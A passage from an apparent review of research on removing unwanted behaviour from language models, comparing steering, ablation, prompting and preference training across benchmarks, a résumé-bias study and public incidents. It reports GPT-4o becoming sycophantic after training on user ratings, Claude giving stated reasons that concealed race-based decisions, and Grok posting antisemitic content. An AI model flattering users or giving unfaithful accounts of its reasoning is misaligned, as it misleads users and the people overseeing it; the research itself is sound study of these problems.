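| Model and measure | No intervention | Prompt | Auto Steer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B, requested behaviour (1–5) | 2.78 | 2.98 | 3.34 | 3.86 |
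| Llama-8B, coherence (1–5) | 4.6 | 4.6 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Llama-8B, accuracy | 64.1% | 66.2% | 46.3% | 52.9% |
| Llama-70B, requested behaviour (1–5) | 3.09 | 3.11 | 3.57 | 3.33 |
| Llama-70B, coherence (1–5) | 4.9 | 4.9 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| Llama-70B, accuracy | 85.5% | 86.9% | 73.4% | 79.0% |

In the smaller model, accuracy was 66% with the prompt and 46% with Auto Steer. In the larger model, it was 87% with the prompt and 73% with Auto Steer. Accuracy with the prompt was close to that of the unmodified model. Sprejer and colleagues conclude that simple prompting offered the best balance.

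The prompt also changed behaviour much less, though. It raised the behaviour score by 0.20 points in Llama-8B and 0.02 in Llama-70B, while Auto Steer raised it by 0.56 and 0.48. The experiment shows that Auto Steer seriously reduces accuracy, but it doesn't compare the two methods at equal efficacy. A prompt with almost no effect on behaviour is unlikely to reduce accuracy, but a stronger one might have reduced it too.

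The results behind the average also differed widely between requests. Academic questions already elicit a formal, balanced style, so steering the smaller model to be diplomatic changed little and left accuracy at 60.8%. Steering it to be educational and accessible cut accuracy to 24.7%, about the level of random guessing. Sprejer and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if the model didn't mark its choice in the required format, so some of the loss may come from formatting errors rather than lost knowledge.

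The paper lists several limits. It tested one steering method only at the vendor's default strength, and a lower strength might have preserved more accuracy. It measured accuracy only on MMLU, used two models from the Llama family, and did not check the automatic ratings against human judgement. None of the 14 requests was to give up an unwanted behaviour, and one was to be misleading and ambiguous.

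### Broad tendencies and exact words

How well steering compares with a prompt also depends on how narrowly the developer defines the target. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) divides its SteerEval benchmark into three levels. At the first level, a model might have to express autonomy. At the second, it has to do so in a certain way, such as by describing its own choices, and at the third it has to use an exact expression, such as "self-authored". Each level includes eight concepts about personality, eight about sentiment and eight about features of language.

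The overall score is the harmonic mean of three ratings, each from 0 to 4, for concept expression, instruction following and fluency. The table shows the average scores for Gemma-2-9B over the three subject areas.

| Method | Broad tendency | Manner of expression | Exact words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 |
| Prompt | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |
| Prompt with three examples | 3.02 | 3.22 | 3.12 |
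| Difference of averages | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
| Vector trained on preferences (RePS) | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |

Both steering methods did as well as the prompts on broad tendencies. When the model had to use exact words, steering with the difference of averages had almost no effect, and even the trained vector did much worse than the prompts. The other two models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, showed a similar decline.

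Sycophancy and rudeness are more like broad tendencies than exact words, so steering may compare better with other methods at reducing unwanted behaviour than its poor average suggests. This is an inference, because Xu and colleagues measured how well models express a concept, not how well they avoid one. They also left out safety-critical subjects and multi-turn conversations, and measured general ability only through instruction following and fluency.

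Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, compared steering with prompting on 50 behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B. They steered the model using the method behind persona vectors (see "Training a model with removal in mind"). On a scale from 0 to 100, steering scored 90.8 for personality traits and prompting scored 87.9. For misaligned behaviour, which includes sycophancy, deception and manipulation, steering scored 71.3 and prompting 69.4. Steering did much worse than prompting when the model had to imitate a public figure, scoring 51.4 against 89.1. They suggest that steering can amplify a tendency but can't easily supply the knowledge that an imitation needs.

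These figures measure how well each method can produce sycophancy or deception, not how well it can reduce them. They suggest that such tendencies have usable directions inside the model. But a direction that is enough to produce a behaviour may not be necessary for it, as Jain and colleagues found with sycophantic personas, so removing it may change little.

Steering also made the answers worse. Relevance averaged 44.0 out of 100 with steering, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two prompted models, and coherence fell from about 88 to 49.3. Bas and Novak averaged these scores over all trials. They tried steering strengths from 1 to 20, and quality approached zero at the strongest settings. If the averages include those settings, they overstate the damage a developer would accept.

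### One edit, many changed behaviours

Other benchmarks measure side effects on behaviour, which tests of ability miss. SteeringSafety, published by Siu and colleagues in 2026, measures these effects across nine aspects of safety. Yang and colleagues cite it, together with the Anthropic case study, as evidence that steering one concept can unintentionally change others. Because SteeringSafety covers a fixed set of safety concepts, it is less informative about ordinary behaviour, such as how thorough or concise an assistant is.

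Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured side effects across 67 behaviours, from explaining code to detecting harmful intent. They used two Gemma-3 models, with 4 and 12 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5-7B:

1. They built a steering direction for each behaviour and kept those that reliably changed the behaviour itself, which left 47 to 52 per model.
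2. For each direction, they found the range of strengths within which the text didn't break down.
3. They steered the model at five strengths within this range on 96 prompts and generated four answers at each strength.
4. A language model scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, from 1 to 4, and they calculated how fast each score changed as the steering became stronger.

Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a statistically significant side effect, or roughly 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The median significant effect changed a score by 0.20 to 0.25 points over the full range of strengths, and the largest in Gemma-3-4B exceeded one point. Steering in random directions changed scores by only about 0.007, so disturbing the model does not by itself explain the side effects.

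The number of side effects varied with the behaviour being steered. In Gemma-3-4B, steering the model to take more initiative affected 36 other behaviours, while steering its detection of harmful intent affected 9. A single pattern explained about 64% of the variation across all pairs. Many directions made the model either explain more and take more initiative, or become terser and more passive. An edit aimed at one behaviour may therefore also change how much the model says.

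The side effects also weren't symmetrical. Steering Gemma-3-4B to be more thorough made it disclose uncertainty more often, but steering it to disclose uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, the two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of cases. The overlap between two directions is the same whichever comes first, so it can't predict these opposite effects, yet researchers commonly assume that an edit is safe if the directions barely overlap. Raw overlap explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and a small overlap with the refusal direction didn't guarantee that steering would leave refusals unchanged.

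Ong and colleagues predicted some side effects of steering without steering the model. They used ordinary text to estimate how steering one layer would change a later layer, then used probes to see which behaviours that change resembled. Among the 10% of side effects they predicted would be largest, the method correctly predicted whether the behaviour would increase or decrease in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. The method might help select targets for removal, but nobody has yet tested it on ablation.

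The study has no prompting or fine-tuning baseline, so it can't show that steering has more side effects than an instruction. Asking a model to be thorough might well change its other behaviour too. The study's scores, which came from a language model, are also uncertain. A second model agreed closely with the first, but human raters, who didn't know how each answer was produced, reproduced the first model's ordering for only four of fifteen main behaviours.

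### Pushing only where it is needed

Some researchers respond that the damage comes from how people steer, not from editing the internal state itself. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) compared a model's internal vectors for the same answer with and without a steering instruction in the prompt. The instruction changed the vectors strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others. Ordinary steering applies the same change at every token, so it also disturbs tokens unrelated to the behaviour.

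Their method, which includes the A-PSR version in SteerScope, learns where to push:

h' = h + α · max(0, h·w + b) · z

Here z is the steering vector, α is the overall strength, and the learned values w and b determine how strongly each token is steered. If h·w + b is −0.3 at one token and 1.2 at another, the first token's vector stays unchanged and the second's moves by 1.2αz. In one version of the training, the method learns to reproduce the changes a successful instruction makes inside the model.

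Heyman and Vandeputte report that the approach compares well with prompting on AxBench. SteerScope also found that A-PSR beats prompting on AxBench's overall score, but it no longer wins outright when the comparison includes more side effects. Learned methods generally had better trade-offs than directions taken from averages or SAE features, so part of the damage comes from the choice of method. Direction removal also has a stronger effect at some tokens than at others, but it doesn't learn which tokens matter for the behaviour.

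Developers can also tune the steering strength. SteerEval's results for broad tendencies depend on this tuning, since Xu and colleagues chose each strength on separate validation questions. Raising the strength first made the concept clearer, then damaged instruction following and fluency. Tuning would probably have reduced the losses that Sprejer and colleagues measured. In SteerScope, however, no steering method beat the tailored prompt outright, even with up to 14 strengths to choose from.

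Zhu and Zhu tried steering for a shorter time. Their method, Prefix Steering, changes the model's internal state over a short span starting at the last token of the prompt, sometimes only at that token, and then lets the model generate the rest without steering. An instruction works similarly, because it stays at the start of the text and influences later words only through attention.

An attention head's output is a weighted average of what it reads from earlier tokens, so changing one token can have the same effect on the output as adding another. Suppose one token has weight 4 and value 1, and the last token of the prompt has weight 1 and value 2. Adding an instruction token with weight 3 and value 6 brings the average to (4 + 2 + 18)/8 = 3. Without the instruction, changing the last token to weight 4 and value 5 gives (4 + 20)/8, which is also 3. Zhu and Zhu prove that such a match exists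 for a single attention head under certain conditions, but they don't claim to reproduce a prompt's effect on the whole model. The match may also become less exact as the model writes more words, because the weights change.

In tests with four models and five tasks, Zhu and Zhu report that short interventions often kept much of the control that continuous steering gives and preserved more general ability. The balance between control and general ability was competitive with prompting and better in some settings. This is the most direct challenge to SteerScope's result, but SteerScope appeared in the same month and doesn't include the method. Zhu and Zhu tested ways of pushing a state towards a direction, so it is unclear whether removing a direction at only one token would suppress a behaviour for the rest of an answer.

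### An easy task for prompts

The benchmarks' tasks may also favour prompts. They involve visible features of the answer, such as mentioning a topic or sounding enthusiastic, which a model trained to follow instructions can readily produce, and the prompts contain no conflicting instructions. When Suau and colleagues gave Falcon conflicting instructions, most of the benefit of the polite instruction disappeared, but damping neurons still reduced toxicity.

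Unwanted behaviour may also be hard for a model to detect in its own answers. A single hiring recommendation can look reasonable even if the model would have given a different one for an applicant of another race or sex. In realistic hiring tests, instructions against bias often fail (see "Hiring tests and deployed assistants").

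## Hiring tests and deployed assistants

In most of the benchmarks, prompts worked better than steering. But in the hiring study by Karvonen and Marks, removing the directions for race and gender worked where written instructions had failed. This study is the strongest evidence so far that removal can work better than a prompt guardrail. However, companies that have had to correct a public assistant quickly have described using prompts, retraining the model or returning to an older version.

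### The résumé test

Karvonen and Marks took 111 real résumés of IT workers and gave each one names and pronouns that signalled a Black or White man or woman. A model then decided whether to interview each applicant. Nothing else in the résumé changed, so they measured bias as the percentage-point difference in interview rates between the groups.

Every prompt contained one of four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a short reminder that discrimination is illegal to several paragraphs on fair hiring. One ruled out discrimination in favour of disadvantaged groups as well as against them. In a plain version of the task, modelled on earlier studies, these instructions seemed sufficient, and the average race gap in four open-weight models was below 2 points.

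The researchers then made the prompts more realistic by adding an employer's name (Meta, General Motors or Palantir) and a description of its culture, mostly copied from its careers page. In some runs they also told the model to accept only applicants in roughly the top 10%. With these details, the average race gap rose to almost 12 points in one model, and gaps reached about 15 points for some individual combinations of model, context and instruction. All the sizeable gaps favoured Black over White applicants and women over men.

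Commercial models had the same problem. With the Meta description, the average race gap was 6.6 points in GPT-4o, 8.4 in Gemini 2.5 Flash and 8.9 in Claude Sonnet 4. Asking for a short explanation before the decision reduced the gap to between 0.2 and 3.8 points, but adding the top-10% rule brought it back up to between 4.6 and 7.7. (Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Claude Sonnet 4 in these runs.)

Rewording the prompt did not reliably reduce the bias either. Of the four instructions tested, the one to check for hidden assumptions left the smallest race gap in two Gemma models but the largest in Mistral Small, at 14.9 points. Karvonen and Marks suspected that diversity language from Meta's careers page was causing the bias, but deleting it from the prompt left gaps of similar size.

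The models' explanations did not reveal the bias. In one setting, Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the applicant's apparent race or gender changed, and none of its written reasoning mentioned either. Its stated reason for accepting "Tamika Williams" was that her IT skills from the military would transfer to the company, but it gave a military background as one reason for rejecting "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé. An employer who read only the rejection would probably have found it reasonable.

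### Neutralising race and gender

The removal had four steps:

1. Karvonen and Marks ran each model on synthetic decision scenarios, which Tamkin and colleagues had published in 2023, with people of different races and genders.
2. At every layer, they took the difference between the two groups' average vectors, using all text positions.
3. They divided each entry of the difference by how much that entry normally varies, so that a few entries with large values would not dominate. They then scaled the result to length one.
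4. While the model worked on the hiring task, they moved the part of every vector that lay along the race or gender direction to the midpoint between the two groups, at every layer and text position.

Step 4 is the affine version of direction removal described in "Three ways to stop a model doing something: removing parts, training and instructing". Taking the directions from synthetic scenarios and testing them on real résumés made the test harder. Karvonen and Marks cite earlier work by Nguyen and Tan, who erased race information from two small models. Their edit roughly halved the bias but worked poorly when the prompt's wording changed.

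The table gives the race gap in percentage points, averaged over the four anti-bias instructions. A positive number means the model favours Black applicants, and a negative number means it favours White applicants. Arrows show the change after the edit.

| Model | Plain task | Meta description | General Motors, top 10% | Race signalled by college |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 → −0.6 | 5.7 → 0.2 | 7.6 → −1.0 |
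| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 → 0.2 | 5.3 → −0.6 | 7.6 → −2.1 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 → 0.5 | 2.5 → 0.0 | 2.6 → 1.0 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 → −0.5 | 5.3 → 0.5 | 2.3 → 0.3 |

Most of the remaining gaps are very small. Each instruction produced about 222 decisions per racial group, so changing one decision moves the gap by almost half a percentage point.

The résumés in the last column had no names but mentioned an alumni group at either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly White university (Georgetown or Emory). Deleting names would not remove this signal. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) also examines bias from subtle social and cultural markers in anonymised résumés. The edit reduced the gap in the last column too, which suggests that it removed information about race in general and not just the model's response to certain names. Colleges differ in more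 than race, though, so the gap may also have had other causes.

Karvonen and Marks describe the gaps after the edit as typically under 1% and always below 2.5%, which is true of averages over the four instructions. The largest average was a gender gap of 2.4 points in Mistral Small. Gaps under a single instruction could be larger, and in one case Gemma-3 12B still favoured women by 5.4 points. An employer would normally use one instruction, so the range matters as well as the average.

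The edited models still received the anti-bias instructions, so the experiment shows what the edit adds to a prompt but not how well it works alone.

### What the edit cost

Karvonen and Marks measured general ability with MMLU. They also measured how often the models recommended an interview across applicants of all races and genders. All figures are percentages.

| Model | MMLU | Interview rate, plain task | Interview rate, Meta description |
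|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9 → 79.8 | 86.9 → 85.5 | 39.7 → 32.9 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7 → 75.2 | 95.2 → 94.9 | 79.6 → 79.3 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3 → 76.2 | 92.8 → 94.6 | 83.1 → 86.7 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2 → 69.5 | 85.6 → 84.9 | 53.5 → 67.0 |

Mistral Small and Gemma-2 lost half a point or less on MMLU. Gemma-3 12B lost 3.7 points, about 8% of its score above chance. Karvonen and Marks suggest that the Gemma-3 models are more sensitive because their internal vectors are unusually long. Few MMLU questions depend on anyone's race or gender, so the edit to Gemma-3 12B must also have disturbed information that the model uses for other tasks.

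Another apparent side effect of the edit is that Gemma-3 12B became much more lenient with the Meta description, although interview rates hardly moved in the plain task. Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in the realistic setting mainly to the correction of bias, but this doesn't fit Gemma-3 12B well. Before the edit, it accepted 48% of White and 59% of Black applicants. If the edit had only removed the effect of race, the new rate would probably fall between the two. Instead, the model accepted 67% of both groups. With the General Motors description and one of the instructions, its overall rate rose from 56% to 80%, even though the model was instructed to accept only about the top 10%.

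Before the edit, Mistral Small accepted 34% of White and 46% of Black applicants. Afterwards it accepted about 33% of each, a drop of nearly 13 points for Black applicants. This is equal treatment, but an employer would want to know that the edit also reduced the number of people who get an interview.

The study did not test writing, programming or long conversations. MMLU scores alone would not have revealed the shift in strictness, and other changes of this kind may have gone unnoticed.

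### Why hiring bias suits removal

Race and gender should not influence a hiring decision, so an edit can delete that information without removing anything the task needs. But deleting a user's opinion to prevent sycophancy would also discard correct opinions.

Removal also works without anyone knowing which group the model favours, because it moves everyone to the midpoint. A developer who steers instead has to push in the right direction by the right amount, and pushing too hard reverses the bias. The direction of hiring bias has changed over time. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), an audit of 14 models, found that an OpenAI model from 2023 favoured White applicants by 2.12 points, one from 2024 favoured Black applicants by 0.61 points, and one from 2026 had no detectable gap. A correction tuned for the 2023 model would have made the 2024 model's bias worse.

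These advantages apply to a model that only screens applicants. A general assistant sometimes needs to know a person's sex, for example to answer a medical question. Karvonen and Marks say they wanted to neutralise the influence of race and gender on decisions without necessarily erasing the concepts, but they didn't test whether the edited models could still use those concepts properly. An employer could avoid the problem by using the edited model only for screening.

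A suitable target doesn't guarantee that every form of ablation will work. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) used a more conventional form on a different test of social bias, replacing the outputs of the ten most biased attention heads with their averages. This reduced the bias score only from 34% to 27%. The two results aren't directly comparable, but information about race or gender may be spread over many heads, and an edit to the residual stream at every layer targets it wherever it comes from.

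Reducing a targeted bias can make untargeted ones worse, according to *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025), which examines both projection-based edits and prompts. Karvonen and Marks measured only Black–White and male–female gaps, so their results don't rule out new bias by age, disability or any other characteristic.

### What later studies add

Karvonen and Marks didn't include fine-tuning in their hiring comparison, though they say that targeted training might eventually reduce the bias. Such training would not be easy to set up. The models already treated the groups almost equally in simple scenarios, so training on those would correct little. The training data would have to include realistic prompts that bring out the bias.

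*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), a study of dialect bias, does include this baseline. It examined models' tendency to continue text written in African American English in standard English. Steering lowered one measure of this bias by 7% to 21% in six models, compared with 3% to 10% for LoRA fine-tuning, and prompting was weaker than steering on every measure. The study found no evidence that steering harmed unrelated abilities. These results support the case for internal edits against bias, but steering leaves the information in the model, and the steered models still often switched to standard English.

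Other researchers have reused the hiring task without repeating the removal. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, gave a modified version to three smaller models, Gemma-2 2B, Gemma-2 9B and Llama-3 8B, and found no significant difference in hiring rates between demographic groups. They then looked for differences inside the models:

1. They built an expertise direction by comparing sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" with sentences by beginners.
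2. They measured how far each applicant's internal vector extended along it.
3. They steered the model along the direction to check whether it influenced decisions.

Steering Gemma-2 2B towards expertise raised the share of applicants it hired from 50% to 75%, and steering it away from expertise lowered the share to 25%. Fuentes and Mueller report that applicants' positions along such directions varied with their race and gender, although hiring rates did not. They argue that a model can therefore pass a test of its decisions and still contain differences that matter in other circumstances.

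The finding fits the original study, in which models seemed fair until the prompt became realistic. But a difference along one direction doesn't prove that a model will discriminate, because other parts of the model may cancel it out. It's also unclear what the direction meant in Llama-3, where rejected applicants often scored higher on expertise than accepted ones.

*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) complicates the comparison with ordinary training. It tested models before and after the training that turns them into assistants, and found small demographic effects before and much larger ones after. The paper concludes that this later training drives the bias. If so, developers who remove race and gender information are deleting information that the base model already had but that later training taught it to use.

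*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, the 14-model audit, found no race gap in the 2026 OpenAI model, which suggests that developers may have corrected the problem in some newer models without ablation. Even in older models, the audit found much smaller gaps than Karvonen and Marks did. Hiring bias depends heavily on the prompt, so a model with no gap in one audit may show one in another. Repeating the résumé test on current models, with and without ablation, would show whether there is still a bias for ablation to correct.

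### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

In April 2025, a routine update made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, so sycophantic that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI traces the problem to reinforcement learning, where several reward signals shape the model. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

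An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. With the main signal alone, the honest answer scores 0.4 higher. If the main signal counts for 40% of the reward and user ratings for 60%, the honest answer gets 0.70 and the flattering one 0.78, so training favours flattery. OpenAI has not published the actual weights.

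OpenAI's tests did not detect the change. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the release process had no evaluation for sycophancy. Ablation would also have required one, since nobody can judge whether a removal has worked without measuring the behaviour.

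OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday, 25 April, and by Sunday something was clearly wrong. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, which it says was meant to mitigate much of the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI gives no measurements of the model's sycophancy before and after the prompt change, so the size of the effect is unknown. OpenAI could change the prompt in one evening, while the rollback took longer but replaced the weights that produced the behaviour. Because a rollback reverts the whole update, it presumably also undid the changes meant to improve the use of memory and more recent data.

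The episode is good evidence that training on human feedback can produce an unwanted behaviour as well as remove one. It can't show whether ablation would have worked better, because OpenAI doesn't report trying it. The company had both versions of the model and could have compared the methods by applying a prompt, an ablation and further training separately to the sycophantic version, adjusting each until sycophancy fell by the same amount, and measuring what else changed. Such a test would also have to check whether the model still agreed with users who were right.

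### Grok's changing instructions

A few written instructions can strongly affect a public assistant such as Grok, the chatbot xAI runs on the social network X. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI updated Grok's public instructions over the 4 July weekend in 2025, telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Grok then posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler.

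xAI's own explanation is slightly different. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the company blamed a code update on 7 July that accidentally restored old instructions. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, these instructions led Grok to mirror the tone of posts on X, including extremist ones. In both explanations, the cause is text that the model received, not a change to its weights.

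To fix the problem, xAI removed the instructions. It kept editing the prompt over the following days, and Grok's answers changed with it. On 8 July, Grok said that there were "potentially infinite" genders, but after new instructions on 11 July, it called this idea "subjective fluff". On 15 July, xAI brought back an earlier prompt that again allowed politically incorrect answers, according to The Decoder's report on a New York Times analysis.

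Lucas Hansen of the nonprofit CivAI told Fortune (2025) that a new system prompt can change a model's behaviour quickly without a full update. This also makes mistakes more likely, since one careless edit affects every conversation at once. In May 2025, an xAI employee added a warning about "white genocide" in South Africa to Grok's system prompt without approval, and Grok repeated the claim in public.

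Deleting a harmful instruction is also easier than what a guardrail usually has to do. Grok's prompt seems to have triggered the behaviour, so removing a few lines could stop it, whereas a guardrail against sycophancy or hiring bias has to override a tendency the model already has. Czopek notes that Grok's training and the material it draws on probably contributed too, and those would remain after a prompt change. xAI also said that it had restructured the surrounding system, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from the prompt change alone. No one tested the same model with the old instructions in place and the components behind abusive text removed, which would have shown whether ablation works despite a bad prompt. The closest evidence is the much smaller Falcon experiment, in which damping neurons reduced toxicity even when the model was prompted to be toxic.

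### Golden Gate Claude and what developers rely on

The best-known public demonstration of an internal edit added a behaviour instead of removing one. For 24 hours in 2024, Anthropic let people talk to a version of Claude 3 Sonnet in which researchers had amplified a feature representing the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* reports that the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll when asked how to spend $10. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

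Anthropic contrasts the edit with a system prompt and fine-tuning, and calls it a "precise, surgical change" to the model's internal activity. The edit was precise in that the researchers changed one known feature, but its effects were broad, since most answers began to mention the bridge even where it was irrelevant. The demonstration shows that the feature can influence behaviour, but not that turning it off would stop Claude from talking about the bridge. Anthropic says that the same techniques can also change the strength of features related to deception or dangerous code, and believes that, with further research, the work could help make AI models safer.

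OpenAI's and xAI's accounts of actual failures describe more familiar methods and don't mention ablation. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* lists better training, revised system prompts, more guardrails, wider testing by users and more evaluations. xAI describes changes to instructions and code. These accounts cover two incidents in 2025, and developers don't publish everything they do, so some may use ablation in commercial assistants today. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes RLHF as a popular remedy for bias in commercial models.

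*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes instructions as one of the few remedies for users of closed models such as Claude and Gemini. In their hiring study, Karvonen and Marks could measure the bias of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, but they could remove race and gender directions only from the four open-weight models. An employer who screens applicants with a closed model would have to ask the model's developer to remove these directions.

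## What preference training leaves inside the model and what it costs

A model that has learned to give polite answers may still contain the components that previously produced insults. To find out, researchers have compared models before and after preference training. Most of these studies use DPO, so their results may not fully apply to RLHF.

### The toxic neurons survive

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, examined GPT-2 Medium. They wrote the output of each MLP block as a sum with one term per neuron:

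MLP(x) = m_1v_1 + m_2v_2 + … + m_nv_n, where m_i = σ(x · k_i)

Here x is the block's input vector. The key vector k_i determines which inputs activate neuron i, and the value vector v_i is what the neuron adds to the residual stream when it is active. The function σ leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps negative numbers to near zero. Training can therefore make a neuron harmless by changing v_i or by keeping m_i low.

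The study had four steps:

1. The researchers trained a classifier on the model's internal vectors to recognise toxic comments, which it did with 94% accuracy. The classifier's weights gave them a toxic direction.
2. They selected the 128 neurons whose value vectors were closest to this direction. Many of these neurons made swear words or insults more likely.
3. They trained the model with DPO on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations of Wikipedia sentences.
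4. They compared the neurons before and after training.

DPO reduced toxicity from 0.453 to 0.208 and raised perplexity from 21.7 to 23.3. It barely changed the toxic value vectors, but the neurons that write them became less active. Many small changes in earlier layers had shifted the residual stream away from the inputs that activate those neurons.

For example, a neuron with k = (1, 0) is active when x = (2, 1), because x · k = 2. If earlier layers shift x by (−2.5, 0), then x · k = −0.5 and the neuron adds almost nothing, although k and v haven't changed. Lee and colleagues conclude that DPO bypasses the ability to write toxic text without removing it. When they reactivated a few of the neurons, toxicity returned to its original level. They suspect the KL penalty is responsible, because it discourages large changes to the model's output, but they didn't test this.

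They also compared DPO with steering at a similar increase in perplexity. Subtracting the toxic direction in the last layer reduced toxicity to 0.245 with a perplexity of 23.6. DPO was slightly more specific than this simple form of steering.

### Small shifts in most neurons

If DPO works mainly by making the toxic neurons less active, then making them less active in the original model should have the same effect. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested this in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* by setting the 256 most toxic neurons to their average activity after DPO and leaving everything else unchanged. This achieved 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity in GPT-2 Medium and less in three larger models: 17% in Mistral-7B, 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and 2% in Gemma-2-2B.

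Both studies find that DPO leaves the toxic neurons in place, but they disagree about how much of DPO's effect these neurons explain. Lee and colleagues' account fits best in GPT-2 Medium, the only model they studied, and even there it explains only a quarter of the effect.

Yang and colleagues attribute the rest to small shifts across all the MLP neurons. After DPO, between 52% and 58% of neurons contributed less to the toxic direction, while the others contributed more. The researchers then went back to the original model and gave the neurons in the first group their post-DPO activations, which meant changing about 57,500 of 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 Medium. This reduced toxicity more than DPO did in GPT-2 Medium and Mistral, and almost as much in the other two models.

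Switching off a few toxic neurons would therefore probably not match DPO. Suau and colleagues likewise found that damping many neurons in MPT-7B and Falcon-7B worked much better than zeroing a few. The new account relies on a single direction to measure toxicity, which is one weakness. When Yang and colleagues tried three directions in GPT-2 Medium, the same neuron could contribute less along one and more along another.

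### An internal edit as strong as DPO

Yang and colleagues also imitated DPO without training. In 55% of the neurons, they weakened each contribution towards toxicity by 1% and strengthened each contribution away from it by 1%. The table compares the original model, the model after DPO and the model with this edit. The perplexities are converted from the paper's logarithms. A higher F1 means that the model's continuations of Wikipedia sentences match the real ones more closely.

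| Model | Toxicity | Perplexity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 / 0.210 / 0.203 | 21.8 / 23.3 / 21.8 | 0.193 / 0.195 / 0.183 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 / 0.241 / 0.241 | 7.0 / 14.7 / 7.1 | 0.225 / 0.221 / 0.196 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 / 0.245 / 0.216 | 100 / 172 / 96 | 0.231 / 0.228 / 0.210 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 / 0.191 / 0.125 | 5.8 / 7.5 / 5.9 | 0.221 / 0.223 / 0.202 |

On Llama, both methods reduced toxicity to 0.241, which allows a rare comparison at equal efficacy. DPO doubled perplexity while the edit hardly changed it, but the edit lowered F1 by 0.029 and DPO by only 0.004. Perplexity and F1 also rank the methods in opposite orders on the other three models, so reporting only one of these measures would have made one method look clearly better.

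The comparison may also favour the edit because Yang and colleagues highlight the settings that performed best against DPO. The edit adjusts neurons slightly without disabling any, so its results support internal editing in general more than they support ablation.

### Changes to one layer, or to style

Chaudhury (2025) argues in *Alignment is Localized* that the effect of preference training is concentrated in the middle layers of the network. He copied internal vectors from the assistant version of Llama-3.2-1B into its base version, one layer at a time, and measured how much more the base model favoured the answers that people preferred. In a follow-up analysis, only layer 8 of 16 helped predict the effect.

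This is weak evidence against a distributed account. The experiment used 80 pairs of answers and compared two published models that differ in more than preference training. Copying a layer's complete vectors also copies whatever earlier layers added to them, so a large effect at layer 8 could come from small changes in layers 1 to 8.

Preference training may also change style more than the behaviour developers care about. *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) trained a small add-on network to improve a model's score on preference data by steering SAE features, then switched off one category of feature at a time. It found that style features in Gemma-2-9B had nearly six times as much effect on the training objective as features related to alignment. A developer who uses preference data to correct one behaviour may therefore change the wording and format of many answers. But *EvalSafetyGap* (2026),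 a survey of safety evaluation, cautions that the evidence does not show that this kind of training affects only style.

### Training that tries to erase the difference

Developers can also design the training to change the model's internal state. Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, use the same kind of pairs as DPO. They train a small classifier to detect whether a continuation is toxic from the internal vector at each token, and simultaneously train the language model to make the classifier fail. A KL penalty keeps the model's predictions on the non-toxic text close to those of the original model.

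If the last layer's vectors for toxic and harmless continuations became identical, the model would give the next word the same probabilities in both cases, so it would be no more likely to produce an insult after another insult than after a polite sentence. In practice, training only approximates this.

In GPT-2 Small, the method reduced toxicity to 0.096 on text like that used in training, compared with 0.151 for DPO. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues report that it made deep, localised changes to the neurons that encode toxicity, unlike the methods they compared it with. So training can change toxic neurons, although ordinary DPO leaves them intact.

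### The alignment tax

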